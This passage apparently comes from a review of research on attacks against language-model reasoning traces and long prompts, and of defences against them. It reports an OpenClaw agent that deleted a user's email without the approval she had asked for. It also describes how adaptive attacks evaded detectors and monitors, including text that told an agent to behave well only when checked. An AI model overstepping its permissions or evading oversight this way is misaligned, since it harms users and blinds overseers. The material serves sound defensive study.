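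Training Kimi on Claude's reasoning would explain the result, but Kimi could also have learned the style from Claude's ordinary output, which is widely available online. Panfilov and colleagues stress that the test can't establish distillation.

### Binding a block to its context

The simplest fix that Panfilov and colleagues propose is to include the customer's account number in the associated data. This would prevent strangers from decoding blocks from public transcripts, and the provider wouldn't need to store anything.

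Binding a block to its conversation is harder, because developers have good reasons to change conversations. They split one into two branches, remove old messages to save space, or switch to a cheaper model halfway through. The proposed solution is a chain in which the associated data of each block depends on the block before it:

*a*ₙ₊₁ = H(user ‖ session ‖ H(*r*ₙ ‖ salt₂) ‖ salt₁)

H is a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint, and ‖ joins the pieces. The reasoning in block *n* is *r*ₙ, and the salts are extra values mixed into the fingerprints. If an attacker copies block 5 from a conversation and sends it alone, the provider has no block 4 from which to compute the fingerprint, so it rejects block 5. It also rejects block 5 if the attacker puts a different block in front of it.

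The chain would also break if an honest application deleted block 4 to save space. Panfilov and colleagues therefore accept a weaker check for shortened conversations, which tests whether the remaining blocks are in their original order. They suggest storing the fingerprints in a Merkle tree, a hierarchy of hashes that lets a provider check any unbroken run of blocks without seeing the deleted ones.

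An attacker could still replay a whole conversation in order. The researchers accept this risk because the attacker would need the full session instead of a single block. They also suggest that a provider never accept the same block twice. This seems unworkable as stated, because an ordinary application resends all its earlier blocks at every turn.

A provider could instead keep the traces on its own servers and give the customer only a reference number. Customers would then have no blocks to leak, but the provider would need more storage, and customers who want nothing retained might object. A provider could also delete the reasoning after each turn, which some already offer. The model then has to continue from the visible conversation alone.

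None of these changes protects blocks that are already online. The provider could protect those only by retiring the old keys and refusing every block made with them, which would also cut honest customers off from the reasoning in their saved sessions.

### The providers' fixes and the remaining gaps

Panfilov and colleagues reported their attacks to the model providers before publication. All of them acknowledged the report, and by August 2026 the attacks no longer worked. The researchers say the main fix was to tie each block to its conversation and to the model that produced it. For OpenAI and Google, this account comes only from the researchers.

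Anthropic's help article *Preserved thinking* confirms that a user could get Claude to print the contents of an encrypted reasoning block by editing the conversation before it. Anthropic now checks that the system prompt, the tools and every earlier message are unchanged, which is stricter than the chain that Panfilov and colleagues proposed. On some models, it also ties blocks to the account that produced them, or to linked accounts, partly to keep leaked transcripts from exposing the reasoning inside them.

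Anthropic introduced the new rules model by model between 1 September and 9 November, according to its *Release notes* (2026). The table shows the rules as they stood after the last change.

| Model | Blocks tied to the earlier conversation | Blocks tied to the account |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | For all accounts | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | For accounts created since 31 August 2026 | Yes |
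| Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 | For accounts created since 31 August 2026 | No |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5, Haiku 4.5 and earlier | No | No |

Anthropic applied the check to new accounts first because it sees the most distillation there. On older accounts, a block with an edited history can still reach Fable 5.1 unless the developer has turned on the check.

Anthropic also limits which models can read which blocks. Only Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 can read the blocks they produce, so an attacker can't pass those blocks to a cheaper model. But according to Anthropic's developer guide *Preserved thinking*, every Claude model can still read blocks from the models in the last row. This doesn't match the researchers' description of the fix, at least for those models. The guide makes no exception for blocks posted before August, so Anthropic doesn't seem to have retired the old keys.

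The old attack may no longer work. Anthropic also uses classifiers to detect distillation, and its release notes list attempts to extract reasoning among the grounds for refusing a request. But these defences must recognise each attack, whereas retiring the key would make the old blocks permanently unreadable. Panfilov and colleagues advise anyone who has shared a transcript with its blocks to assume the contents have leaked.

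Customers who reach Claude through a reseller may not get the same checks. On OpenRouter, which passes requests to many model providers, enforcement for Fable 5.1 depends on which provider handles the request.

Better encryption also can't close Green's timing leak, because the model reasons longer for one value of the secret than for the other. Green suggests that a model would have to check whether a request is allowed before reasoning about it, but notes that this check often requires reasoning. Encryption is similarly limited in protecting the blocks, because the model has to read its earlier reasoning to use it, and an attacker may still get it to repeat that reasoning.

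The new checks can cause problems for honest developers. An application that shortens or edits its history now gets an error on the affected models unless the developer drops the thinking blocks. Without those blocks, the model may have to redo some of its thinking, which Anthropic warns can use many more output tokens. Anthropic also tells developers who remove a password from a conversation to delete every thinking block after the point where the password first appeared.

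In November, Anthropic also began testing a feature that keeps a conversation on its servers for up to an hour after its last use, which is a step towards the server-side storage that Panfilov and colleagues proposed.

### The case for and against hidden traces

Anthropic's main argument for encryption is that a model trained on stolen reasoning can gain dangerous capabilities without the original model's safeguards. The other argument is that traces can contain harmful content, as in the example about stealing cars. Developers often avoid training a model to keep such content out of its traces, because the model might learn to hide its reasoning.

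Customers also can't see which personal details a block of hidden reasoning contains or whether someone has planted an instruction in it. They must rely on the provider's summary, and Panfilov and colleagues found summaries that misrepresented the reasoning. On one competition problem, the summary described Opus 4.8 working through the geometry step by step, but the decoded trace began with the model recognising the problem and stating the correct answer before calculating anything. Some decoded GPT-5 traces were barely legible, which a tidy summary would conceal.

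Panfilov and colleagues suggest that providers might eventually stop encrypting the reasoning of older models, so that more people could check how these models think. Competitors would gain less from an old model's traces than from a new one's. But harmful material in the old traces would still become public, so a provider would need to consider that risk separately.

Trace inversion weakens the commercial case for hiding reasoning traces, because a competitor can get part of the benefit from answers and summaries. It doesn't weaken the safety case for hiding them. Customers have the strongest case for seeing a trace when it contains private data, since they can't redact text they can't read. Providers could address much of that concern without publishing any reasoning, by deleting it after each turn or warning customers when a reasoning block contains personal data.

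### A safety instruction lost from a long session

OpenClaw, the agent that led Green to the encrypted blocks, also had a well-known failure in February 2026. Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, wrote on X that her OpenClaw agent had started deleting her email, although she had told it to suggest what to delete and wait for her approval. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer hosting it.

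No attacker was involved. According to Yue, the agent had worked well on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that the software had to compact the conversation, replacing older messages with a summary, and her instruction was lost. This is her own diagnosis, but it fits how compaction works. Anthropic's compaction tool, for example, can summarise older turns while keeping the latest ones word for word, so an instruction from the start of a session is kept only if the summary includes it.

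In the experiments with padded prompts, the model had the whole prompt in its context but failed to act on it properly. Yue's agent had lost the instruction, so even a model that used its context perfectly would have made the same mistake. An attacker who can fill an agent's context, such as with a very long document, could in principle cause the same loss of instructions on purpose.

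## Tests of defences for the reasoning trace

Some attacks on reasoning have a direct remedy. A company can strip counterfeit tags from incoming text, encrypt traces or cap their length, and a developer can add safety examples to maths training. Other defences try to make the reasoning itself harder to corrupt, or to catch the corruption in time. They work through training, the model's activations, a second model or the architecture. Most do well against fixed lists of attacks, but few have been tested against an attacker who knows how they work.

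### Training a model to recover from a bad start

Guan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment in December 2024. They taught models the text of the company's safety rules and trained them to reason about those rules before answering. This meets two of the conditions that Zaremba and colleagues later listed, that the model knows its rules and that it can apply them. But during training the model writes all of its own reasoning, so it gets little practice in correcting a trace that begins badly.

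Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* that, without practice, models are poor at recovering from unsafe reasoning. They took the first 200 words of a small, unsafe model's reasoning about each harmful request in StrongREJECT and made other models continue from there. The average share of safe answers fell from 58% to 37% for four larger models from the same DeepSeek family, and from 95% to 77% for Qwen3-4B, a much safer model from another family. Von Recum and colleagues had seen models recover from nearly every false step in maths, so that skill evidently doesn't carry over to refusal.

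RECAP, the remedy from Peng and colleagues, adds bad openings to reasoning traces during reinforcement learning. For half of the safety prompts, another model writes the first 500 words of the trace. This opening leans towards helping if the request is harmful and towards refusing if it is harmless. The model in training continues from there and is rewarded for the final answer alone, so it scores well only if it abandons the opening. After training, the model writes its whole trace as usual.

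The researchers trained two models on 1,000 harmful requests, 1,000 harmless requests that a model might wrongly refuse, and 3,000 maths problems. The table gives the results for the smaller, 8-billion-parameter model. The middle column shows the results of ordinary reinforcement learning on the same prompts. Higher scores are better in every row.

| Test | Before | Ordinary training | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|
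| StrongREJECT, safe answers | 58% | 97% | 99.7% |
| StrongREJECT with an unsafe opening | 45% | 79% | 98.7% |
| WildJailbreak, safe answers | 24% | 73% | 89% |
| XSTest, helpfulness on harmless requests | 90% | 78% | 92% |
| MATH-500, correct answers | 81% | 82% | 84% |

Ordinary training made this model refuse more harmless requests, a common side effect called over-refusal. RECAP avoided this. On the larger model, neither method reduced helpfulness on XSTest. The WildJailbreak row matters most for everyday use because the attacker in that test controls only the prompt, and the model writes its own opening.

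The openings have to contain unsafe reasoning. When the researchers used safe reasoning instead, the model did worse than with no openings at all, presumably because it could earn the reward by continuing the reasoning it was given. Using unsafe openings on every harmful prompt also worked less well than using them on half, because a model given an opening every time never practised starting a trace itself.

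RECAP adds little to the compute needed to run a model. Traces became slightly longer on safety questions and shorter on maths. The developer needs access to the model's weights and must run a round of reinforcement learning, but can reuse bad openings from a different model. Openings from a small Llama model worked about as well for training Qwen3-4B as those from a model related to Qwen.

### Refusal lost just before the answer

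A model can also recognise a harmful request throughout its trace and then answer it anyway. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, trained a probe to predict from a model's activations whether it would refuse, and applied the probe at every point in the trace. In several poorly aligned models, the predicted chance of refusal rose during the reasoning and levelled off at about the same height as in safer models. It then dropped sharply at the last few tokens, the fixed text that closes the reasoning before the reply. Safer models such as Qwen3-Thinking showed little or no drop. When the researchers cut the reasoning short, the drop became smaller and the models refused more often.

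This matters for refusal dilution, the gradual weakening of the refusal signal that Zhao and colleagues proposed. They measured how the signal at the last token changed with the length of the trace. A low value could mean that the signal had faded slowly or that it had just collapsed.

The probe may have learned to detect harmful subjects rather than an intention to refuse, though, because Yin and colleagues trained it on refusals of harmful requests and ordinary answers to harmless ones. In that case, a high score in the middle of a trace would mean only that the model had recognised the harm.

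Yin and colleagues' next experiment gives better evidence that something suppresses refusal at the end. They scored each attention head by how far it pushed the last tokens towards or away from refusal, and found a small group that pushed them away from it. Switching off about 3% of the heads lowered the attack success rate to below 10%. They don't consider this a practical fix. The same heads may have other useful functions, the remaining heads may compensate, and switching off too many can make the text incoherent.

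They instead used the drop in the probe's score to choose training data. From 40,000 safety examples, they picked the 700 on which the score fell furthest between its peak and the end of the trace, then fine-tuned two DeepSeek models on those examples.

| Training data | JailbreakBench attacks that succeed | WildJailbreak attacks that succeed | MMLU-Pro accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32% / 31% | 19% / 38% | 42.7% / 45.4% |
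| All 40,000 examples | 2.5% / 1% | 2% / 1% | 40.7% / 42.9% |
| 700 selected examples | 5% / 3% | 6% / 6% | 41.7% / 44.7% |

(Each cell gives the 8-billion-parameter model first and the 7-billion one second.) With the small set, the models score a few points lower on safety but lose only about one point on general knowledge, instead of two or more. The comparison doesn't include a random set of 700 examples, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from the selection. The ability tests also don't measure over-refusal.

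### Steering the model as it reads the request

Steering adjusts a model's activations while it runs, and only where they look dangerous. It leaves the weights unchanged, whereas training affects how the model handles every request.

Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Risk*, first measured where the danger lies. They gave 15 reasoning models 41,000 prompts each, and had two of the same models rate every trace and every answer from 1 to 5 on 20 safety principles, such as privacy and physical harm. A score of 4 or more on any principle made that part of the output unsafe. Apart from cases where both parts are unsafe, there are two ways to fail:

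- **Leak:** the trace is unsafe but the answer is safe. Asked how to poison someone's food, one model considered doses and ways to avoid detection, then declined to help.
- **Escape:** the trace looks harmless but the answer is unsafe. Asked for recipes that might exist in a video game, the same model planned a list of themed items and then gave instructions for real weapons.

Traces scored worse than answers on average in all 15 models, but the largest gap was 0.028 points on the five-point scale. Most prompts caused no trouble in either the trace or the answer, so the rare serious failures barely affect the average.

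Li and colleagues then built a defence from the same ratings. For each principle *k*, they averaged a model's activations over prompts with safe outcomes to get *s*ₖ, and over prompts with unsafe outcomes to get *u*ₖ. They then scaled the difference *s*ₖ − *u*ₖ to length one, like Zhao and colleagues' refusal direction, to get a direction *v*ₖ from unsafe to safe.

When a new prompt arrives with activations *h*, the method checks for each principle whether *h* lies closer to *u*ₖ than to *s*ₖ by more than a set margin. It then replaces *h* with

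*h*′ = *h* + α Σ *v*ₖ

where the sum includes only the principles that failed the check and α sets the strength. A request about forging a medical certificate might trigger the directions for legal compliance and medical misinformation and leave the other 18 alone. The best results came from a single adjustment in the last layer while the model read the prompt.

The table shows how many outputs were unsafe before and after steering, for two sets of about 2,000 prompts. The first set comes from the same sources as the prompts used to compute the directions, and the second comes from new sources.

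| Model | Prompts | Unsafe traces | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-1.5B | Same sources | 551 → 390 | 587 → 489 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-1.5B | New sources | 336 → 158 | 425 → 342 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B | Same sources | 354 → 197 | 360 → 203 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B | New sources | 598 → 370 | 632 → 348 |
| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | Same sources | 237 → 54 | 212 → 161 |
| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | New sources | 322 → 120 | 314 → 163 |

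Steering helped in every test, but many failures remained. The 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model still gave unsafe answers to about one in six prompts from new sources.

As a side effect of steering, at least 107 of MiMo's 161 remaining unsafe answers on the first set followed a trace that looked safe. Anyone who relied on reading traces would have missed them. This minimum comes from subtracting the number of unsafe traces from the number of unsafe answers. Cases where both are unsafe cancel out, which leaves the number of escapes minus the number of leaks. MiMo had 25 more leaks than escapes before steering and 107 more escapes than leaks afterwards.

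The DeepSeek 7B model kept 97.7% of its accuracy on three general tests, while MiMo lost more. Li and colleagues did not measure over-refusal. When they removed the check on each principle and switched on all 20 directions for every prompt, the unsafe rate of the smallest model fell by only 5 percentage points instead of 45. The unsafe rates in this test are all multiples of 5%, so it may have used as few as 20 prompts.

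### A detector trained on random text

A model's activations can also reveal that it has mistaken one speaker for another. The software that assembles a prompt always has a record of where each piece of text came from. A detector can compare that record with the activations and flag any part of a tool result that the model represents as something other than tool output.

Edelman and colleagues first tried asking two open models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B, who had sent a given passage. The models' answers exposed every forged user message. But when the forgery also told the model to attribute everything to a tool, this check caught none of the forgeries on Gemma and 25% on Qwen.

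The researchers then trained role probes on whole conversations, whereas Ye and colleagues had used single tagged passages. The conversations had genuine role markers, but every message consisted of words drawn at random from the model's vocabulary. Random words give no hint of who wrote them, so the probe has to learn how the model itself keeps track of the speakers. The probe reads every layer, scores each token in a tool result, and judges the whole result by the highest score. An attacker therefore can't hide a forged sentence by surrounding it with pages of harmless text.

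With a threshold set to allow false alarms on 0.1% of clean material, the probes flagged all 1,000 conversations with forged users and none of 1,000 clean ones, on both models. With that sample size, the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as 0.4%. The probes also caught all 1,000 conversations that carried the extra instruction to lie. In a broader test, they caught over 99% of the injections that had fooled the model at least once in eight runs, with no false alarms, and did better than classifiers trained on realistic injections.

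The probe costs very little to run, but it needs access to the model's activations, which only the provider of a closed model has. It also detects nothing except false speakers. An injected instruction that makes no attempt to pose as the user won't set it off. Forged reasoning is a borderline case. The probe looks for any text that the model doesn't treat as tool output, but its training conversations contained no reasoning traces, and the tests used forged users. (Edelman and colleagues note that Anthropic also uses probes to flag injected instructions for Claude Opus 5.)

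### A second model that watches the first

A company that can't see a model's activations may still be able to read its reasoning trace. Wang, Zhou and colleagues proposed a monitor for such cases in *Beyond Content Safety* (March 2026). A second language model reads each step of the trace as it appears and checks it for nine types of error, including misread questions, faulty logic, loops and drifting off the task. If the second model finds an error, it stops the first.

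The best version, based on Gemini 3 Flash, identified the exact step where the reasoning first went wrong in 87% of 450 flawed traces. It wrongly flagged two of 193 correct traces (1%). With the list of errors, the model found the right step in 94% of the loops, compared with 2% without the list.

The researchers also ran the monitor, this time based on GPT-4o, during live attacks. BadChain's success rate on DeepSeek-V3.2 fell from 78% to zero. The OverThink decoys raised Phi-4-mini-reasoning's output to 30 times its usual number of tokens, and the monitor reduced it to about a quarter of the usual number.

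A quarter of the usual length means the model stopped early. The user avoids a wrong answer or a large bill but gets no answer, as with a hard cap on length, so an attacker who only wants the service to fail still succeeds. To provide an answer, the monitor would need to remove the planted text and start again, which Wang, Zhou and colleagues did not test.

The monitor adds little delay because it works in parallel, but it can require a lot of computation. It receives the whole trace so far at each step, so checking a 10,000-token trace made up of 100 steps of 100 tokens means processing about 505,000 tokens, unless the provider can reuse earlier computation. The false-alarm rate was measured on worked maths solutions, and the long traces of current reasoning models may trigger more alarms because they contain many false starts.

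The monitor treats a blank line as the end of a step. In one failure, a model fell into a loop with no blank lines, so the monitor waited until the loop ended and then tried to quote all of it. The attack took 42 seconds without the monitor and 50 with it.

The monitor also does not check for harmful content. A clear, well-organised plan for a crime contains none of the nine errors, so the monitor would not flag the leaks in *Chain of Risk*.

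### Separate channels for each role

With all of these methods, the model still receives one stream of text divided by tags. Changing the architecture could make it harder for the model to mistake who is speaking.

A language model first turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. A role embedding is a second list, one for each role, which the software adds to the embedding of every token from that role. A word from a web page is then marked as tool output, so the model doesn't need the last tag to identify its role. The attacker can't alter this mark because it isn't text. *Role embeddings* (Panickssery and Ackerman, 2025) and *Instructional Segment Embedding* (2025) both proposed this method.

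Su, Yang and colleagues (2026) go further in *Multi-Stream LLMs*. They give the user, the model's reply and the reasoning separate streams that run side by side, like columns in a table. At each step, the model reads the next token from every input column and writes one in every output column. Each new token can depend on everything in earlier rows:

*P*(all streams) = Π P(token *t* of stream *h* | all tokens before *t* in every stream)

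The product runs over all streams and all positions. An attacker can't get even a perfect imitation of a reasoning trace from a web page into the reasoning column, because the software decides which column the page goes into.

Su and colleagues report that this makes models more resistant to prompt injection and mostly preserves their performance on ordinary tasks. A row takes about as long to compute as a single token does now. The main drawback is in training, which requires examples of such parallel conversations. Few exist naturally, so the researchers had other language models write them.

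A reliable record of the speaker helps only if the model uses it. The reasoning column must still depend on the web page's column for the model to read the page. In ordinary training data, the column and the writing style nearly always indicate the same speaker. Edelman and colleagues' small models learned to rely on style in this situation, although they had reliable tags. Training would probably have to include text that imitates one speaker's style in another speaker's column. According to Edelman and colleagues, the studies of role embeddings and separate streams did not test forged role markers.

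### When the attacker knows the defence

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, give a strong reason to distrust results from fixed tests. They attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. For each defence, they repeatedly proposed attacks, scored them and built on what worked. Programs ran some of these loops, and over 500 people took part in a competition. The success rate rose above 90% against most of the defences.

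MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, let through 2% of the attacks in a standard test, but the adaptive attack succeeded 96% of the time. Of four detectors, three failed more than 90% of the time and the fourth failed 71% of the time. MELON, another defence, runs an agent a second time on a harmless summarising task and raises an alarm if it makes the same tool calls. Automated search got past MELON 76% of the time without information about its design, and 95% of the time with it. The successful attack used an instruction to behave well if the agent was only summarising. In a subset of scenarios, automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human attackers collectively succeeded in all of them.

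None of the 12 defences specifically protects reasoning traces, and the attackers had advantages that real ones may lack. Nasr and colleagues set no limit on computing power, and the search against the detectors had access to each detector's confidence scores. Someone who plants text in a web page may get one attempt and no feedback. A user with an API account is closer to the attacker Nasr and colleagues had in mind.

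The most serious attempts to break a defence for reasoning have targeted RECAP, and its own developers made all of them. In one, Peng and colleagues replaced the entire trace with unsafe reasoning, so that the model could only write the answer. The two RECAP models still gave safe answers 98% and 96% of the time, compared with 70% and 73% after ordinary training. In another, they gave the trace a bad opening, waited for the model to recover, then told it to start over and repeated the opening. After three rounds, 97% of answers were still safe.

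Both attacks follow a fixed script and don't adapt when they fail. A third attack, GCG, does search, using the model's weights to optimise a string of characters added to the request. It succeeded 12% of the time against RECAP and 29% against ordinary training. But Nasr and colleagues consider such methods unreliable on language models and recommend the other kinds of search. They also argue that training on attacks gives real robustness only if the attacks keep adapting during training, and RECAP's bad openings came from models that didn't change. The 12% is therefore best read as a minimum for how often a search-based attack could succeed against RECAP.

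The other defences have had easier tests. Both Yin and colleagues and Li and colleagues used only fixed sets of prompts. Steering does nothing if the activations for a harmful prompt lie closer to the safe average, and someone with the weights could search for wording that puts them there. *Beyond Content Safety* describes the monitor as resilient to adaptive attacks in its abstract, but its discussion says that this still needs study, and the live tests used known attacks. An attacker who knew about the blank lines could try to make the model write without them.

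Nobody has reported an attack optimised against the role probe. The instruction to lie targeted the model's own account of who was speaking, which the probe does not use. The probe might hold up better than the detectors that Nasr and colleagues broke, because it reads the model's own activations. Those detectors classified text independently of the model, so an attacker could look for wording that fooled the model and that the detector did not flag. If the probe picks up the same signal that makes the model obey, any text that escapes it should also fail to pass for the user's. But if the signal is only related, a search could find text that the model treats as the user's and the probe misses. An attacker could also avoid the probe by not posing as the user. Several of Nasr and colleagues' successful attacks presented the malicious step as company policy, or as something the agent had to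 do before it could finish the user's task.

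## Tests of defences for long inputs

Anil and colleagues tried to train models to resist many-shot attacks but did not succeed. Each kind of training made the model safer at first, but the model still learned from harmful examples in the prompt as fast as before. Later researchers got better results with a different training set, and with a short text added to the end of the prompt. A company can also screen long inputs before the model acts on them, though detectors that work on short text may fail on long text. In agents, the software that shortens their history can also delete the rules they are supposed to follow.

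### Starting point and slope

A defence can change three numbers in the power law for many-shot attacks, −log *P* = *C n*^(−α) + *K*. Raising *C* makes a harmful reply less likely when the prompt contains few examples. Lowering α, the slope, makes each further example less useful to the attacker. Raising *K* limits the attack however many examples the prompt contains.

Suppose *K* is zero and the attacker wants −log *P* to fall to some level *L*. Solving for the number of examples gives

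*n* = (*C*/*L*)^(1/α)

The table uses the same invented values as before (*C* = 8, α = 0.5) and is for an attacker who wants a 37% chance of success, so *L* = 1.

| Effect of training | *C* | α | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 0.5 | 64 |
| Safer starting point | 16 | 0.5 | 256 |
| Much safer starting point | 32 | 0.5 | 1,024 |
| Flatter slope | 8 | 0.25 | 4,096 |

Doubling *C* from 8 to 16 makes a harmful reply about 3,000 times less likely after one example, so the model looks far safer in an ordinary test. But an attacker can offset this with four times as many examples. At 250 tokens each, 1,024 examples fill only about a quarter of a one-million-token context window.

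Anil and colleagues found that ordinary safety training raised *C* and left α about the same. They then trained a model on harmless replies to prompts with up to ten harmful examples, and tested it on prompts with up to 30. Again, only *C* improved. Reinforcement learning on similar prompts, with a smaller model from the Claude 2.0 family, also raised *C* but left α and *K* about the same.

A higher *C* may be enough to protect a model with a short context window. But adding a second jailbreak to the prompt can lower *C* again, so Anil and colleagues doubt that a defence will last if it doesn't change the slope.

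### A warning before and after the prompt

They also tried two defences that change only the prompt. With 205 harmful examples, the undefended attack succeeded 61% of the time on Claude 2.0. Putting 20 examples of refusals at the start lowered this rate to 54%, while putting a warning about trick questions before and after the user's text lowered it to 2%.

The 2% was measured on one old model, against one fixed attack that wasn't adapted to get around the warning. The paper is also unclear about which requests the figure covers, because the main text gives the figures for deception but the appendix describes 256 questions from every category of misuse. Anil and colleagues didn't measure whether the warning makes the model worse at ordinary tasks or more likely to refuse harmless questions, and they call for such tests before anyone relies on it.

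### Fine-tuning on invented role tags

A many-shot prompt normally marks its fake conversation with the model's own role tags. A company that hosts a model can delete these tags from the user's text, so the attacker has to use substitutes. This defence looked unpromising on Claude 2.0. When Anil and colleagues swapped the tags, translated them or replaced them with "Question" and "Answer", the slope hardly changed and the attack seemed to get stronger.

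Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, combined this kind of cleaning with fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 4,000 examples, including many-shot attacks that ended in a proper reply. Half of the attacks used the real tags and half used invented ones. The remaining examples were ordinary conversations and number puzzles, included to preserve the model's ability to learn from examples.

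The table shows how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the replies appropriate when the attack filled the context window. Filling it took 28 examples for the third set and 48 for the others. When the defence removes the real tags, the attacker uses invented ones.

| Attack | No defence | Tags removed | Fine-tuned | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, first set | 56% | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| Harmful questions, second set | 71% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
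| Harmful questions, third set | 79% | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| Insults | 4% | 27% | 100% | 99% |

Removing the tags was enough for the harmful questions, perhaps because this small model couldn't make sense of the invented tags. Ackerman and Panickssery expect larger models to gain less from cleaning alone.

Unlike Anil and colleagues, the two researchers found that fine-tuning also flattened the slope on three of the four sets, so further examples no longer made the bad reply more likely. On the first set, the slope remained, and they estimate that jailbreaks would begin at around 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. That is four times what their model can read, but only about 3% of a million-token window.

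They attribute the difference from the earlier study to the invented tags in their training data, but attack length could also explain it. Their training attacks had up to 49 or 65 examples, depending on the type, and their tests stopped at 48, whereas Anil and colleagues trained on ten and tested on 30. The newer result may therefore show only that training works at the lengths it covers.

The side effects were small. The model refused fewer harmless requests and learned a new task from examples as well as before. In long ordinary conversations, though, both judges more often preferred the original model's replies.

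### SafeEnd

*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeEnd, a defence that needs no training. SafeEnd adds one fixed example, a harmful question followed by a refusal, after the user's request.

The idea came from measurements of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers recorded the activations at the end of a harmful request and reduced them to two dimensions that separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. When one harmful example preceded the request, its activations were close to those of harmful prompts. They moved steadily towards those of harmless prompts as the number of examples increased to 2, 4, 8 and 16.

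They explain this drift as a temporary form of fine-tuning. On their account, reading *N* examples shifts the request's internal representation *Z*(*x*) in roughly the same way as training on them would, although the weights stay fixed:

Δ*Z*(*x*) ≈ −(η/*N*) Σ ∇*Z*(*x*) · ∇*L*(example *i*)

*L*(example *i*) is the training loss on one harmful example, which falls as the model becomes more likely to give the answer in that example. The gradients ∇ describe how the loss and the representation respond to small changes in the weights, and η is the step size. The added refusal should then produce a shift in the opposite direction.

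The drift is a useful observation, but the formula doesn't explain the defence well. The formula averages over the examples, so it predicts no larger shift from 256 examples than from 16 unless η also grows. The models also process text from left to right, so an example placed after the request can't change the request's representation and can affect only what comes later, including the reply.

The formula also doesn't account for order, but the position of the refusal mattered. On Llama, the many-shot attack succeeded 63.5% of the time with no defence, 58% with the refusal at the start, 42.5% with it in the middle and 4.2% with it at the end. A simpler explanation is that the model gives most weight to what it read last. That would also explain why refusals at the start of the prompt had so little effect in Anil and colleagues' tests, and it suggests that the second half of their warning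 accounted for most of its effect.

The next table shows attack success rates on HarmBench requests before and after the defence, and scores on school maths problems. Crescendo and X-Teaming are the many-turn attacks described earlier.

| Model | Many-shot | Crescendo | X-Teaming | Maths score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.5% → 4.2% | 77% → 0% | 60% → 0% | 78.1 → 77.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.5% → 3.5% | 48.8% → 0% | 42% → 0% | 89.8 → 89.5 |
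| GPT-4o | 10.2% → 4.5% | 46% → 0% | 89.3% → 0% | 93.8 → 93.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% → 4.2% | 57% → 0% | 36.4% → 0% | 92.5 → 92.3 |

(The paper describes these as results for 32 examples. But elsewhere it gives Qwen's undefended rate as 22% at 32 examples and 39.5% at 256, so the many-shot column may show each model's worst case.)

Scores on six other tests, two of them with long documents, fell by less than one point. Wrongful refusals hardly rose on Llama, but on Qwen they rose from 1.6% to 3.2% on one of two tests. With 32 to 256 harmful examples, the attack succeeded at most about 4% of the time on each of the four models.

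A score of zero against every many-turn attack is surprising for a defence that adds one fixed piece of text. The judge, Llama Guard 3, checks only whether a reply is harmful, so a model that responded to the added example instead of the attacker would also score zero. The nearly unchanged maths scores are evidence against this explanation, but they come from single questions rather than long hostile conversations.

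The prompts were also short by current standards, averaging about 1,600 to 5,300 tokens. Crescendo and X-Teaming adjust to the model's replies, but Chen, Zhang and colleagues didn't test an attacker who knows the refusal is coming and writes the prompt to get around it. They also didn't test harmless padding, and their account doesn't explain why it would weaken refusal, as Kim and colleagues saw on Llama models.

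### Planted instructions in long documents

Position also matters in prompt injection. The sandwich defence, an older method, repeats the user's task after the untrusted text. *MINE* (2026) compares it with a new method that uses statistical measures to locate the injected passage. The comparison includes adaptive attacks on Llama-3.1-70B, with short and long documents.

| Defence | Attack success, short / long | Correct answers, short / long |
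|---|---|---|
| None | 90% / 99% | 14% / 3% |
| Sandwich | 16% / 40% | 80% / 59% |
| MELON | 17% / 9% | 10% / 1% |
| MINE | 5% / 23% | 85% / 65% |

Few attacks succeeded against MELON on long text, but this is weak evidence that it works, since the model almost never answered the question. The other two defences did much worse on long documents than on short ones. The new method let through at most 3.3% of ordinary attacks on long documents. The rise to 23% under adaptive attacks illustrates why Nasr and colleagues insist on adaptive tests.

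### Probes for very long prompts

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors for requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe needs little extra computation because it reuses activations that the model computes anyway. Training a probe on long text is much harder because the activations for prompts of up to a million tokens don't fit in the chips' memory, and it cost 22 times as much as training on short text.

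The researchers therefore looked for a probe that would work on long prompts after training on short ones. Their test on long inputs placed a harmful request before, after or between whole code repositories on related subjects, so it directly measured resistance to harmless padding. In another test, they used Gemini 2.5 Pro to disguise attacks as stories.

| Detector | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Many-turn attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed |
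|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, average over all tokens | 99% | 0.5% | 63% | 48% |
| Attention probe, short training | 88% | 0% | 36% | 43% |
| Attention probe, long training | 1% | 1% | 29% | 36% |
| Probe, highest ten-token window | 3% | 1% | 26% | 42% |
| Probe, highest single tokens | 0% | 44% | 3% | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 6% | 0.7% | 14% | 21% |

The first probe fails because it averages over all tokens, so 200 harmful tokens among 900,000 others make up 0.02% of the average. An attention probe gives suspicious tokens more weight, but its softmax still dilutes them in a long enough text. Using only the highest-scoring tokens avoids dilution but flags almost half of the harmless prompts, because each of a million tokens is a chance for a false alarm.

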